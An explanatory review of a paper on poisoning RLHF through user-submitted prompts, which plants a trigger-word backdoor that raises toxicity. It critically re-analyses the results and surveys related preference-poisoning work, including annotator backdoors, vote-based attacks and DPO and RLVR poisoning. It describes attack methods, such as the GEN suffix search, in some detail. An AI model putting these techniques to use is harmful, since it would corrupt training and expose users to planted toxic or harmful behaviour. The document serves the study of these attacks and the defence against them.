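# "The Dark Side of Human Feedback": poisoning RLHF through users' prompts

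## How can a user's prompt, with no rating attached, corrupt a model's training?

Companies that run chatbots often keep the prompts their users type and train later versions of the model on them. *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* describes an attack on that practice. A few users submit specially chosen prompts, the company trains on them along with everyone else's, and the finished model gives more toxic answers whenever a particular everyday word appears in a question. When the word is absent, the model is supposed to behave normally. The paper is by Bocheng Chen, Hanqing Guo, Guangjing Wang, Yuanda Wang and Qiben Yan, of Michigan State University, the University of Hawaii at Mānoa and the University of South Florida. They posted it on 1 September 2024, and Chen still listed it as a preprint in a 2025 CV.

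"The Dark Side of Human Feedback" reports that models trained on data with 1% crafted prompts had toxicity scores up to two times higher when the chosen word appeared. It concludes that a covert compromise is "not only feasible but potentially inevitable" for any model trained on users' prompts, though all its experiments ran offline on small open models.

The attacker writes only prompts, without writing answers for the model to imitate or rating the answers it gives. How these prompts can corrupt training depends on what developers use them for.

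### What the prompts are for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people would rate highly. The standard early recipe comes from InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built in three steps:

1. Contractors write good answers to prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
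2. Contractors rank several of the model's own answers to the same prompt, over 33,000 prompts. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. The gap between two answers' numbers gives the odds that a person would prefer one to the other, so a gap of 1 means a predicted preference of about 73%.
3. The language model answers 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

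In step 3, Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts, all from users of OpenAI's programming interface and none with human labels. During training, the model writes a new answer to each prompt, and the reward model alone grades it. The reply the user originally saw is not used. Training recipes have since added many more stages, as Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but the stages that still use a reward model follow the same basic loop of prompt, answer, score and update.

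For each prompt and answer, the quantity that step 3 tries to raise is

R = r(x, y) − λ · KL( M(y|x) ‖ M₀(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. M is the language model in training, and M₀ is a copy of it frozen before step 3 began. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities for its answers have moved from the frozen copy's. It is zero when the two match and grows as they differ more. The number λ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

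Developers apply that penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want. If training optimizes too hard against the reward model, the language model starts to score well with answers that people would dislike. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes the usual pattern, in which true quality first rises roughly with the square root of the divergence, then declines past some point. Some developers now omit the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models as recent examples, and Lambert connects the trend with training on reasoning tasks, where a program can check the answer.

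The attack exploits the same gap between score and quality. In ordinary over-optimization, a model happens to produce answers that the reward model overrates. Chen and colleagues' attacker looks for such answers in advance and submits prompts that will produce them.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The trigger might be a small white square in image recognition, but in this attack it is a word. Chen and colleagues used a political figure's name in most tests and also tried "USA", "China" and "iPhone".

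These triggers are unusual for the field. Vassilev and colleagues, writing about the closely related term "trojan", say that a trigger must be rare in normal use, because otherwise the planted behaviour would spoil ordinary performance and make users suspicious. A rare trigger suits an attacker who plans to type it later. Chen and colleagues want a common word, such as a politician's name, because their attacker is trying to reach ordinary people who ask about the politician, though any of them might notice the planted behaviour.

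Like any customer, the attacker can only send prompts and read replies. They don't know which base model the company will train or which reward model will score its answers, so they prepare the attack entirely on surrogates, freely available models that they hope will behave similarly. Chen and colleagues used GPT-2, a small, old language model, in place of the base model and a public classifier of offensive tweets in place of the reward model.

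The attacker then depends on the company to collect the prompts, keep them and use them in step 3. Chen and colleagues assume that some fraction will reach training, citing InstructGPT's use of customer prompts and statements by OpenAI and Anthropic about training on user content. They estimate that a handful of accounts could supply enough prompts. The attack succeeds if the trained model is more toxic when the trigger appears and, on everything else, at least as well behaved as it was before training.

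The attacker in "The Dark Side of Human Feedback" corrupts training by changing the set of prompts on which the model practises. The reward model scores responses to the attacker's prompts by the same rule as any others, but the attacker has chosen prompts for which those scores are mistaken. The abstract says that the attack "subtly alters the reward feedback mechanism", but the method leaves the reward model's weights unchanged. A developer who audited every rating behind the reward model would find nothing, because the attacker never submitted one. *LLM Hypnosis* describes a different attack, which a single user can mount with upvotes and downvotes.

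### How a wrong score becomes a habit

Lambert gives the rule that underlies all the reinforcement learning algorithms in this family. The update makes an answer more likely if it scores better than expected and less likely if it scores worse, and the algorithm has no other measure of whether an answer is good.

In an invented example, the trigger is "bicycle". The training data contain an ordinary prompt asking how to cook rice and an attacker's prompt that makes a remark about people who ride bicycles. At first, the model answers each prompt civilly half the time and nastily half the time. The reward model penalizes the nasty answer about rice, which is crude abuse, but not the nasty answer about cyclists, which expresses contempt in polite words. It also penalizes the civil answer about cyclists for its wording, because that answer happens to describe a bloody accident.

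| Prompt | Answer | Reward | Compared with the prompt's average | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking rice | Civil | 0.9 | +0.4 | More likely |
| Cooking rice | Nasty | 0.1 | −0.4 | Less likely |
| Attacker's, with "bicycle" | Civil | 0.6 | −0.1 | Less likely |
| Attacker's, with "bicycle" | Nasty | 0.8 | +0.1 | More likely |

The KL penalty slows this change but does not reverse it. If each prompt could be treated separately, the exact solution to the objective above would multiply each answer's starting probability by e raised to the power of reward divided by λ, then rescale the probabilities to sum to one. With λ at 0.1, the probability of the nasty answer about cyclists rises from 50% to 88%, while that of the nasty answer about rice falls to about 0.03%. Raising λ to 1 limits the nasty cyclist answer to 55%, but it also leaves 31% of the answers about rice nasty, because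 the penalty limits desirable changes as well as harmful ones.

So far the model has only learned to answer one prompt unpleasantly. For the attack to work, it must do the same for other prompts containing the word "bicycle", and only for those. The behaviour can spread because a language model uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update made for one prompt changes the answers to similar ones. If the attacker's prompts vary in everything except the word, the word is the most reliable sign that an unpleasant answer will be rewarded. Meanwhile, the model learns to stay civil when the word is missing, from the rice prompt and thousands like it. The reward contains no term for the association, which is a by-product of which answers were rewarded on which prompts. Chen and colleagues give behavioural evidence that it forms, by comparing the finished model's answers with and without the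 trigger.

Honest users also ask about bicycles, and the reward model will usually score civil answers to their prompts higher. Each such prompt weakens the link that the attacker is trying to build. A more common trigger reaches more people once the model is in use, but it should also appear in more honest users' prompts during training. The attacker's share of the prompts containing the trigger may therefore matter more than their share of the whole dataset.

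### What "toxic and highly rewarded" means

The attack requires answers that are toxic and still score well. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues scored answers with ready-made text classifiers rather than a model of human preferences. The reward was the classifier's estimate that an answer was non-toxic or, in one case, that its sentiment was positive. A separate classifier measured toxicity, so when an answer has both high reward and high toxicity, the two classifiers' results conflict.

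A sentiment classifier can reasonably give a high reward to text that a toxicity classifier flags, since a cheerful sentence can be abusive. When both classifiers are meant to detect toxicity, at least one of them must be wrong, and the scores alone cannot settle which. If the reward model missed an insult, training reinforces the insult, which is a real danger. If the measuring classifier flagged a harmless sentence, training reinforces harmless text that raises only the measured toxicity. Because the method selects for disagreement, it will pick up some of both errors.

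The size of this overlap also limits the attack. A reward model that recognised every toxic answer would leave no suitable prompts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that the attack's effectiveness depends on how well the reward model detects toxic behaviour. They add that no existing reward model catches everything, which is surely right. But this dependence fits poorly with the abstract's claim that the vulnerability holds "irrespective of the reward model".

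### Finding the prompts

Chen and colleagues argue that the attack fails if the user simply sends in many sentences that mention the trigger. On a 2.7-billion-parameter open replica of GPT-3, they compared the scores of answers to prompts with and without the trigger, and the trigger generally lowered the score. Because training discourages low-scoring answers, a random batch of trigger sentences would mostly teach the model to drop whatever it had been saying about the trigger, including toxic remarks. This explanation is plausible, though it rests on comparing score distributions on one model. An attacker needs the less common prompts where the trigger brings out toxicity and the score stays high.

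The first method, called selection-based (SEL), searches existing text for sentences that draw a toxic, high-reward answer with the trigger and a benign one without it. The attacker runs a large collection of sentences through the surrogate language model, scores the answers for toxicity and reward, and checks how both scores depend on the trigger. The prompts need not look hostile, because the method selects them for the answers they provoke. Several examples in the paper's appendix are scraps of ordinary prose.

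SEL's weakness is that those answers came from GPT-2. Another model may continue the same sentence quite differently, and then the prompt won't poison the training. The target model also changes during training, so a prompt that works at first may stop working.

The generation-based method, GEN, tries to fix the answer in advance. The attacker starts from a sentence that is already known to be toxic and well scored, puts it into the prompt together with the trigger, and adds a short string of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) whose job is to make the model repeat the sentence back. An automated search picks the string by lowering the loss

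L(s, p) = −log P( s | s ‖ p )

where s is the target sentence, p is the added string, and ‖ means that the two stand side by side in the prompt. P is the probability that the surrogate model, given that prompt, answers with exactly s. The loss is zero when repetition is certain. At a probability of one half it is about 0.69, and at one in a hundred about 4.6, so pushing the loss down is the same as making the echo more likely. The search uses the model's gradients to suggest which tokens to swap, a technique that other researchers had developed for getting chatbots to break their rules. Chen and colleagues report that the finished prompts made the surrogate model repeat the target sentence every time.

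Putting the toxic sentence in the prompt makes the search practical. Without it, the search would have to find, among an astronomical number of candidates, a string that makes the model produce one particular sentence. Language models, however, already tend to repeat text in their prompts. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) measured this tendency by feeding a model the same sentence 100 times and tracking the average probability of its tokens at each repeat. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on reading text from images, describes the pattern as self-reinforcing, with a phrase growing more probable at each new occurrence. GEN needs only the first repeat, which the added string has to trigger. The drawback is that anyone who reads the prompt can see the toxic sentence.

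Copying is also why GEN should carry over to other models better than SEL. Language models in general tend to echo their prompts, whereas GPT-2's response to a stray sentence is peculiar to GPT-2. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving both sets of prompts to several base models before any training. The GEN prompts drew answers high in both toxicity and reward across the models. The SEL prompts earned similar rewards, but on the GPT-3 replicas their answers were not consistently toxic, so there was less toxicity to reinforce. GEN can make an unknown language model produce the chosen sentence, but the attack still depends on the unknown reward model overrating that sentence as the surrogate did.

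The training algorithm could matter too. Chen and colleagues used PPO, which compares each score with a learned estimate of the expected score, so a repeated sentence that scores above the estimate is reinforced until the estimate rises to match. Lambert describes newer algorithms that compare an answer only with other answers to the same prompt. If a GEN prompt worked perfectly under one of those, every answer would be the same sentence with the same score. No answer would score above the average, so the prompt would not change the model, leaving aside any KL penalty.

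## How strong was the effect in the experiments?

Chen and colleagues ran their attack on four open models. One was Llama-2-7B-chat, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot that Meta had trained to behave safely. The other three, from the research group EleutherAI, have 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues label these "GPT-3", but they are GPT-Neo models, open imitations of GPT-3 with no safety training.

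The standard training set held 4,000 prompts from two public collections. Chen and colleagues drew only on the least toxic tenth of *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a set of 100,000 prompts for measuring how readily language models produce toxic text. They also took opening lines from DailyDialogue, a collection of 13,118 written conversations about everyday life. The team trained with PPO, and in most runs the reward came from a hate-speech classifier built by Meta.

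"The Dark Side of Human Feedback" tested each finished model on 700 Wikipedia comments that human raters had marked as toxic, both with and without the trigger. The model generated 100 tokens in reply to each. Another classifier scored every reply from 0 to 1, and the paper reports the average.

This setup looks like an adaptation of Hugging Face's *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*, a tutorial for its reinforcement learning library, TRL. The tutorial uses a Meta hate-speech classifier as the reward, two of the same GPT-Neo models, RealToxicityPrompts for training and toxic Wikipedia comments for testing. Chen and colleagues cite the library but not the tutorial, so the link is an inference, and some details differ. The tutorial trains on fairly toxic prompts, to give the model something to unlearn, and tests it on 400 comments with 30-token replies. Still, the training process under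 attack is much closer to a tutorial exercise in detoxifying a small model than to how a company builds a chatbot.

An average toxicity of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the replies were vile or that all of them were slightly unpleasant. For the untrained 2.7B model, the Hugging Face tutorial reports a mean of 0.19 with a standard deviation of 0.32. Scores between 0 and 1 can only spread that widely if most are near zero and a minority are near one. If Chen and colleagues' scores are distributed the same way, a higher average mostly means more replies that are clearly toxic.

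But every test prompt was an abusive comment, so the experiments measure how much worse a model responds to abuse when the abuse mentions the trigger. Chen and colleagues report no scores for civil questions about the politician, the kind most users would ask.

### The Llama-2 results

The main results are for Llama-2, with a politician's name as the trigger. The SEL method selects existing sentences, and the GEN method makes the model repeat a chosen toxic sentence. The difference column comes from subtraction, and the last column gives the increase that Chen and colleagues report.

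| Method | Poisoning rate | Without trigger | With trigger | Difference | Reported increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 0.079 | 0.074 | −0.005 | −6.3% |
| SEL | 1% | 0.109 | 0.138 | +0.029 | +26.5% |
| SEL | 5% | 0.156 | 0.169 | +0.013 | +7.6% |
| SEL | 10% | 0.120 | 0.168 | +0.048 | +39.6% |
| SEL | 20% | 0.079 | 0.203 | +0.124 | +157.4% |
| SEL | 50% | 0.136 | 0.204 | +0.068 | +50.4% |
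| GEN | 1% | 0.078 | 0.254 | +0.176 | +226.9% |
| GEN | 5% | 0.131 | 0.179 | +0.048 | +36.2% |
| GEN | 10% | 0.134 | 0.184 | +0.050 | +37.1% |
| GEN | 20% | 0.129 | 0.232 | +0.103 | +79.4% |
| GEN | 50% | 0.139 | 0.217 | +0.078 | +56.4% |

At a poisoning rate of 1%, or 40 prompts in a set of 4,000, the model poisoned with GEN had an average toxicity score of 0.078 without the trigger and 0.254 with it. If every reply scored 0 or 1, that would be about 55 toxic replies out of 700 without the trigger and 178 with it. On the same assumption, SEL at this rate would add only about 20 toxic replies.

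The percentages are relative increases, so they depend heavily on the score without the trigger. SEL at 20% and SEL at 50% produced almost identical toxicity with the trigger, 0.203 and 0.204, but the reported increases are 157.4% and 50.4% because the second model was also more toxic without the trigger. An attack that makes all answers more toxic therefore looks weaker than one that affects only the triggered answers. The relative increase is a reasonable measure of how specific the backdoor is, but a poor measure of how toxic the answers are.

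Chen and colleagues summarize the Llama-2 results as an increase of 26.5% to 226.9%, but those are the two figures at a 1% poisoning rate. Across all the rates, the range starts at 7.6%. Their statement that SEL's increases ran from 26.5% to 157.4% is wrong.

More poison also doesn't steadily strengthen the attack. GEN's triggered score falls from 0.254 at 1% to 0.179 at 5%, rises to 0.232 at 20%, and falls again at 50%. By contrast, Fu et al. (2025) found in *PoisonBench* that the effect of poisoned preference data grew in proportion to the logarithm of the poisoning rate. The uneven pattern here could have a real cause, perhaps that a model that sees more of the attacker's prompts also gets more training against the trigger's other toxic associations. Chen and colleagues don't test any such cause, and the simplest explanation is that the 1% run came out unusually high.

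A poisoned model is stealthy if it behaves well when the trigger is absent. Without the trigger, eight of the ten poisoned Llama-2 models scored above the untrained model's toxicity of 0.079, most of them by more than 50%. The two exceptions, GEN at 1% and SEL at 20%, also have the largest reported increases, partly because the increases are calculated relative to toxicity without the trigger, which was low in both.

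The poison may not have caused that rise. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on ordinary, harmless instructions and found that both became substantially more willing to fulfil harmful requests. They cite earlier experiments with the same outcome on Llama-2-7B-chat. The comparison is loose, because those models learned by imitating written answers, whereas Chen and colleagues rewarded non-toxic ones. A Llama-2 model trained on clean prompts would have settled the matter, but Chen and colleagues report neither that nor a Llama-2 model trained on randomly chosen sentences containing the trigger. Their only baseline is the model before any of their training, so the effects of the poison can't be separated from the effects of training.

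### The GPT-Neo results

The GPT-Neo experiments include both missing comparisons: "clean" models trained without the attacker's prompts, and "random" models trained with unselected sentences that contain the trigger. Each cell below gives toxicity without the trigger, then with it.

| Model and training prompts | Clean | Random | SEL | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7B, RealToxicityPrompts | 0.217 / 0.200 | 0.151 / 0.166 | 0.166 / 0.189 | 0.204 / 0.346 |
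| 2.7B, DailyDialogue | 0.166 / 0.056 | 0.153 / 0.130 | 0.118 / 0.201 | 0.167 / 0.252 |
| 1.3B, RealToxicityPrompts | 0.267 / 0.265 | 0.316 / 0.238 | 0.204 / 0.290 | 0.235 / 0.321 |
| 1.3B, DailyDialogue | 0.220 / 0.164 | 0.315 / 0.256 | 0.208 / 0.235 | 0.148 / 0.199 |
| 125M, RealToxicityPrompts | 0.225 / 0.225 | 0.334 / 0.302 | 0.329 / 0.340 | 0.269 / 0.298 |
| 125M, DailyDialogue | 0.125 / 0.222 | 0.192 / 0.169 | 0.176 / 0.173 | 0.118 / 0.243 |

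GEN looks strongest on the 2.7B model. With the trigger present, its toxicity was 0.346 against the clean model's 0.200 after training on RealToxicityPrompts, and 0.252 against 0.056 after training on DailyDialogue. Chen and colleagues report these differences as 14.6% and 19.6%. These percentages are absolute differences in toxicity score multiplied by 100, whereas the Llama-2 percentages were relative increases. As relative increases, the differences here are 73% and 350%. The 350% is so high largely because the clean model's 0.056 is the lowest triggered score in the table. On DailyDialogue, GEN's score is 0.122 above the random model's, compared with 0.196 above the clean model's.

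Results for the smaller models are less consistent. On the 1.3B model with DailyDialogue, random sentences gave a triggered score of 0.256, higher than SEL's 0.235 and GEN's 0.199. SEL scored lower than the clean model in two of the six settings, including the 2.7B model with RealToxicityPrompts. GEN scored above the clean model in all six settings, but above the random model in only four.

The most troubling result comes from the clean 125M model trained on DailyDialogue. Its training included no poisoned prompts, yet its toxicity rose from 0.125 without the politician's name to 0.222 with it. That gap of 0.097 is wider than most of the gaps GEN produced on Llama-2. Before training, the same model was 0.079 *less* toxic when the name appeared. Ordinary training therefore moved the gap by 0.176, which equals GEN's headline gap on Llama-2.

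The attack was stealthier on GPT-Neo than on Llama-2. In ten of the twelve poisoned GPT-Neo models, toxicity without the trigger fell below the untrained model's. The exceptions were both methods on the 125M model with RealToxicityPrompts, where GEN's toxicity was only 0.004 above the untrained model's. The difference between GPT-Neo and Llama-2 probably reflects their initial toxicity. The two larger GPT-Neo models began at 0.305 and 0.325, so almost any training against toxicity would improve them, whereas Llama-2-chat began at 0.079 and had little room to improve.

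Chen and colleagues also tested whether the trigger's position matters by replacing names anywhere in the test comments with the politician's name. On the 2.7B model, GEN scored 0.29 and SEL 0.21, compared with 0.18 for the random model and 0.13 for the clean one. The model had apparently learned to react to the name even when it didn't open the prompt.

Chen and colleagues also measured fluency using perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to a language model. At a 6% poisoning rate, the poisoned models' replies had perplexities between 11.7 and 15.1, close to the clean model's 13.5 and 17.3. A few sentences later, though, they give the same 13.5 and 17.3 for the SEL model. Low perplexity is also weak evidence of quality for an attack that trains a model to repeat sentences, since repeated text is very predictable.

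### Other triggers, rewards and training settings

A politician's name attracts insults on the internet anyway. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the attack on GPT-Neo with "USA", "China" and "iPhone".

| Trigger | Random | SEL | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA | 0.243 / 0.206 | 0.195 / 0.229 | 0.243 / 0.361 |
| China | 0.254 / 0.229 | 0.222 / 0.302 | 0.262 / 0.324 |
| iPhone | 0.155 / 0.156 | 0.196 / 0.251 | 0.141 / 0.267 |

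These results are among the clearest in the paper. Both methods raised toxicity for every trigger, while random sentences barely changed it or lowered it. The result for "iPhone" is useful because the model had presumably learned less hostile language about phones.

There is less evidence that the attack works across reward models. Chen and colleagues tried a different toxicity classifier and a sentiment classifier as the reward model, both on the 125M model with DailyDialogue. Under the new toxicity classifier, GEN's triggered score was 0.191, against 0.130 for random sentences. Under the sentiment classifier it was 0.175 against 0.151, and SEL slightly lowered toxicity. Neither classifier was the one the attacker had used to prepare the prompts, which counts in the attack's favour. But both are small text classifiers, and GEN's lead under the sentiment classifier is just 0.024. These tests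 are too narrow to support the abstract's claim about all reward models.

On the 2.7B model, Chen and colleagues tried poisoning rates of 3%, 6% and 10% and averaged the results. GEN's triggered score was 0.291 and SEL's was 0.273, compared with 0.198 for the clean model and 0.217 for the random model. But the gap between triggered and untriggered answers was about twice as large for SEL (0.117) as for GEN (0.055). GEN is the stronger method in most of the tables, but SEL's larger gap here is a reason to be careful about ranking the two.

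PPO collects a batch of answers and can then update the model on that batch several times. Each pass is called a PPO epoch, and the developer chooses how many to run. Chen and colleagues compared 20, 30 and 40 epochs and concluded that more epochs make a model more vulnerable, because its average toxicity was lowest at 20. This is plausible, since each additional pass gives the same few poisoned prompts more influence. Across the three settings, the trigger gap ranged from 0.045 to 0.117 for SEL and from 0.014 to 0.055 for GEN, while the clean model's gap stayed slightly negative. Their account of the trend is muddled, though, because they also describe the gap as "inversely proportional" to the number of epochs, which would mean that the trigger had less effect with longer training.

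These settings are also far from normal practice. Ouyang and colleagues used a single PPO epoch for InstructGPT, and Hugging Face's current TRL documentation, *PPO Trainer*, gives a default of four. A developer choosing between one and four epochs can learn little from a trend between 20 and 40. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a study of training on preference data, reports that several epochs per batch destabilized training. Unstable training would make the differences between runs larger.

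Chen and colleagues also varied the size of the training set on the 125M model, keeping the poisoning rate at 10%. For SEL, toxicity changed by −0.1 points with 4,000 prompts and +4.4 with 12,000. For GEN, it changed by +4.4 points with 12,000 prompts and +2.6 with 20,000. They conclude that dataset size has a significant influence, but it's hard to see a trend with one small model and differences of a few points. Since the number of poisoned prompts grew with the dataset, the test also doesn't show whether a fixed number of them would have less effect in a larger dataset.

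### How much could be chance

Chen and colleagues do not mention repeated runs, random seeds, error bars or significance tests in the text or tables. They have posted only one version of the preprint, so there is no later revision that might report these details.

If individual scores vary as much as they did for Hugging Face, an average over 700 replies has a standard error of about 0.01, and two such averages need to differ by roughly 0.03 before sampling luck becomes an unlikely explanation. SEL's gaps on Llama-2 at 1% and 5% are smaller than that. The real noise may be larger. The results list the untrained 125M model's triggered score once beside each training set, as 0.197 and 0.144, although neither set could have affected it. Either the measurement can vary by 0.05 or somebody made a copying error.

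That covers only the testing. Training the same model again with a different random seed gives a different model. In the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues measured, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained one configuration three times and got benchmark scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Both studies used other tasks and measures, so their numbers don't transfer directly, but GEN's 1% result could be a single odd run like the 68.7.

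Comparing a model's scores with and without the trigger removes some of this noise, because a run that makes the model ruder in general raises both scores. This seems to have happened on the 1.3B model, where random sentences led to a higher score with the trigger than the attack did. The random-sentence model scored 0.256 with the trigger and 0.315 without it, so it was toxic in both cases and the trigger made it milder. GEN's model was less toxic overall, but the trigger raised its score from 0.148 to 0.199. A user who asks about the politician would get more toxic answers on average from the random-sentence model, but only GEN's result is evidence of a planted association.

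The tables contain nine GPT-Neo settings with a random comparison, six for the politician's name and three for the other triggers. In all nine, the trigger raised toxicity more (or lowered it less) after SEL training than after random training, and the same is true of GEN. If each comparison were an independent coin flip, a given method would beat random training in all nine settings once in 512 tries. The comparisons aren't fully independent, since both methods share the same random models, but chance alone is unlikely to produce this pattern. The average trigger gap over the nine settings is +0.092 for GEN, +0.044 for SEL and −0.029 for random sentences.

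Prompts alone can very probably tie toxicity to a word in a small model, and the choice of prompts matters. The typical GEN gap of about 0.09 is a better guide to the effect's size than the 0.176 behind the headline.

The results are less clear about how few poisoned prompts the attack needs. Chen and colleagues don't give a poisoning rate for the GPT-Neo results in the two tables, and the rates they give elsewhere for these models are between 3% and 10%. The only results they label as 1% are the two Llama-2 runs, which they report without a clean or random model for comparison.

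## How does it differ from other ways of poisoning human feedback?

Even as a tentative result, 1% is surprisingly low. A year earlier, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) estimated that an attacker would need to poison about 5% of the data, even when able to falsify ratings as well as write prompts. Chen and colleagues seem to have achieved more with less access and a fifth of the poisoning rate. The two results are compatible only because the attackers had different goals and targeted different training systems.

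### Attackers who falsify ratings

Rando and Tramèr imagined a dishonest annotator, one of the people who compare a model's answers for its developer. The annotator writes harmful requests, ends each with a secret word such as "SUDO", and marks the more harmful of two answers as better. If the attack works, the reward model learns to score harmful answers higher whenever the word appears. A chatbot trained against that reward model then obeys any harmful request that ends with the word.

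They simulated this by altering part of a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons and training Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Reward models trained on the unaltered data gave the safer answer the higher score in about 75% of test pairs. When 0.5% of the comparisons (212) were poisoned, that figure fell to about 44% with the trigger present, so the reward models favoured the harmful answer more often than not. With 4% poisoned, it fell to about 30%. Without the trigger it stayed near 75%, so a developer running the usual accuracy test would not have noticed the poisoning.

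Transferring the backdoor to the chatbot was much harder. Rando and Tramèr trained chat models with PPO against the poisoned reward models, then scored the chat models' answers to 224 test prompts with a clean reward model. The trigger made answers clearly more harmful only when the poisoning rate reached about 5%. A rate of 3% was enough if PPO ran for two epochs instead of one, though the effect was weaker. A rate of 3% was also enough if all the poisoned data concerned one topic, such as murder, but that backdoor spread little to other topics.

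PPO is an obstacle because the attacker does not control what the model writes during that stage. A corrupted reward model can reinforce a harmful answer only after the language model produces one, and a model that has learned to refuse rarely does. Rando and Tramèr suggest that a higher poisoning rate helps the attack partly because it gives the model more chances to produce such answers. They also suspect that RLHF tolerates some false ratings because it already has to handle disagreement among honest annotators.

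Other researchers falsified preferences for different purposes. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) flipped selected rankings to make a model write longer answers, which take more computation to produce. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tried to make a model praise or criticize a chosen target, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, by adding comparisons equal to 1–5% of the original data. The attack succeeded in 18 of 24 cases. The developer in these experiments used a simpler method than PPO, sampling 32 answers to each prompt and training the model to imitate the one with the highest reward.

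Baumgärtner and colleagues also poisoned the written answers that the language model learned to imitate before training with the reward model. They estimate that corrupting the reward model alone would probably work only if the language model already expressed the desired opinion of the target in more than about 5% of its answers. This fits Rando and Tramèr's explanation, since a reward can't reinforce a remark that the model almost never makes.

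Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes part of the obstacle by training the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports planting a similar backdoor through DPO by poisoning 0.5% of the data when the most effective comparisons were selected, compared with 4–5% when they were chosen at random. Selecting them required first training the target model on clean data and inspecting it. The best choices for Llama 2 barely overlapped with those for two other models, so an outsider who prepared the attack on a stand-in model would lose much of this advantage.

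These attacks needed their own methods because, as Fu et al. point out in *PoisonBench*, many earlier backdoor techniques were designed for one specific task and did not carry over directly to preference data.

Even Rando and Tramèr's 5% may be too low for an attacker who can only falsify ratings. For simplicity, they had also included the poisoned data in the supervised stage, where the model imitates written answers before any reinforcement learning. They state that the attack works without this. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested the stages separately on Llama 3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3, and their results point the other way:

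- Poisoning 5% of the preference data alone had almost no effect after PPO.
- Poisoning 2% of the supervised examples of refusals gave the attacker a success rate above 90%, but clean PPO then reduced it to near zero.
- Doing both produced a working backdoor in the larger models. Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest, resisted.

The 2% is a share of 4,500 refusal examples, so it amounts to only about 90 items in a supervised dataset of 24,500. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean training deactivated the backdoor without removing it, and that the corrupted reward model reactivated it. The evidence for the first result is flawed because it is unclear which model produced the 5% figure. The caption attributes it to Qwen3 1.7B, but the same chart shows the combined attack succeeding, while the text says that this model resisted.

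If the finding holds, an attacker can make a model answer harmful requests it normally refuses only if the model has some tendency to answer them and is rewarded for doing so. Rando and Tramèr's attacker met both conditions because the same poisoned data entered both training stages.

### Users with a vote

A developer can vet a small group of annotators more easily than the many users of a chatbot, and some chatbots let users vote on answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026, a team from MIT and IBM Research studied an attacker who can only send prompts and vote on the answers.

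This attacker can't write the answer that enters the training data, so they ask the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvote the response when it picks the false one. The randomness matters because upvoting would change the model little if it already gave the false statement every time, and there would be nothing to upvote if it never did. Two 7-billion-parameter models produced the false statement in about 47% and 68% of trials, and GPT-5 did so in 43%.

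The main experiments trained one of the small models, Zephyr-7B, directly on positive and negative votes, without a reward model. The attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples. One false claim concerned an invented animal called a wag. Before the attack, the model chose the false description in 5% of multiple-choice tests. The attack raised this to 51%, or to 65% if the attacker had added the question "What is a Wag?" to each poisoned prompt. Scores on a small test of general knowledge hardly changed.

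The attack was much weaker on open-ended questions. When the team asked about the invented animal or a piece of fake financial news, the model usually answered as it would have before. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave the poisoned answer only 16% of the time. Insecure code was the exception. With the original 200 examples, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its answers to open-ended coding tasks. *LLM Hypnosis* suggests that it is easier to shift a model towards something it already knows how to do than to replace a fact.

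The attack in *LLM Hypnosis* was much weaker under DPO. The poisoned answer appeared in just 11% of multiple-choice tests and 5% of open-ended ones, far below 51% to 65%. *LLM Hypnosis* describes the effect under DPO as comparable, but these results weaken the claim that the vulnerability does not depend on the training method.

The team also varied the amounts of poisoned and ordinary data, and found that success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model chose a fake news item in 73% of multiple-choice tests, up from 34% with no poison. Rando and Tramèr had concluded the opposite. In their experiments, two passes over data with 3% poison had less effect than one pass with 5%, even though the two passes showed the model more poisoned prompts in total. But the second pass repeated the same examples instead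 of adding new ones, so their test doesn't settle the question.

### Contributors of training problems

Many developers now also train models on mathematics, science and programming tasks, where a program checks the final answer. Sanderson and colleagues left this kind of training out of their study because it contains no human preferences to falsify. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, showed that an attacker can still poison it through the prompts. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

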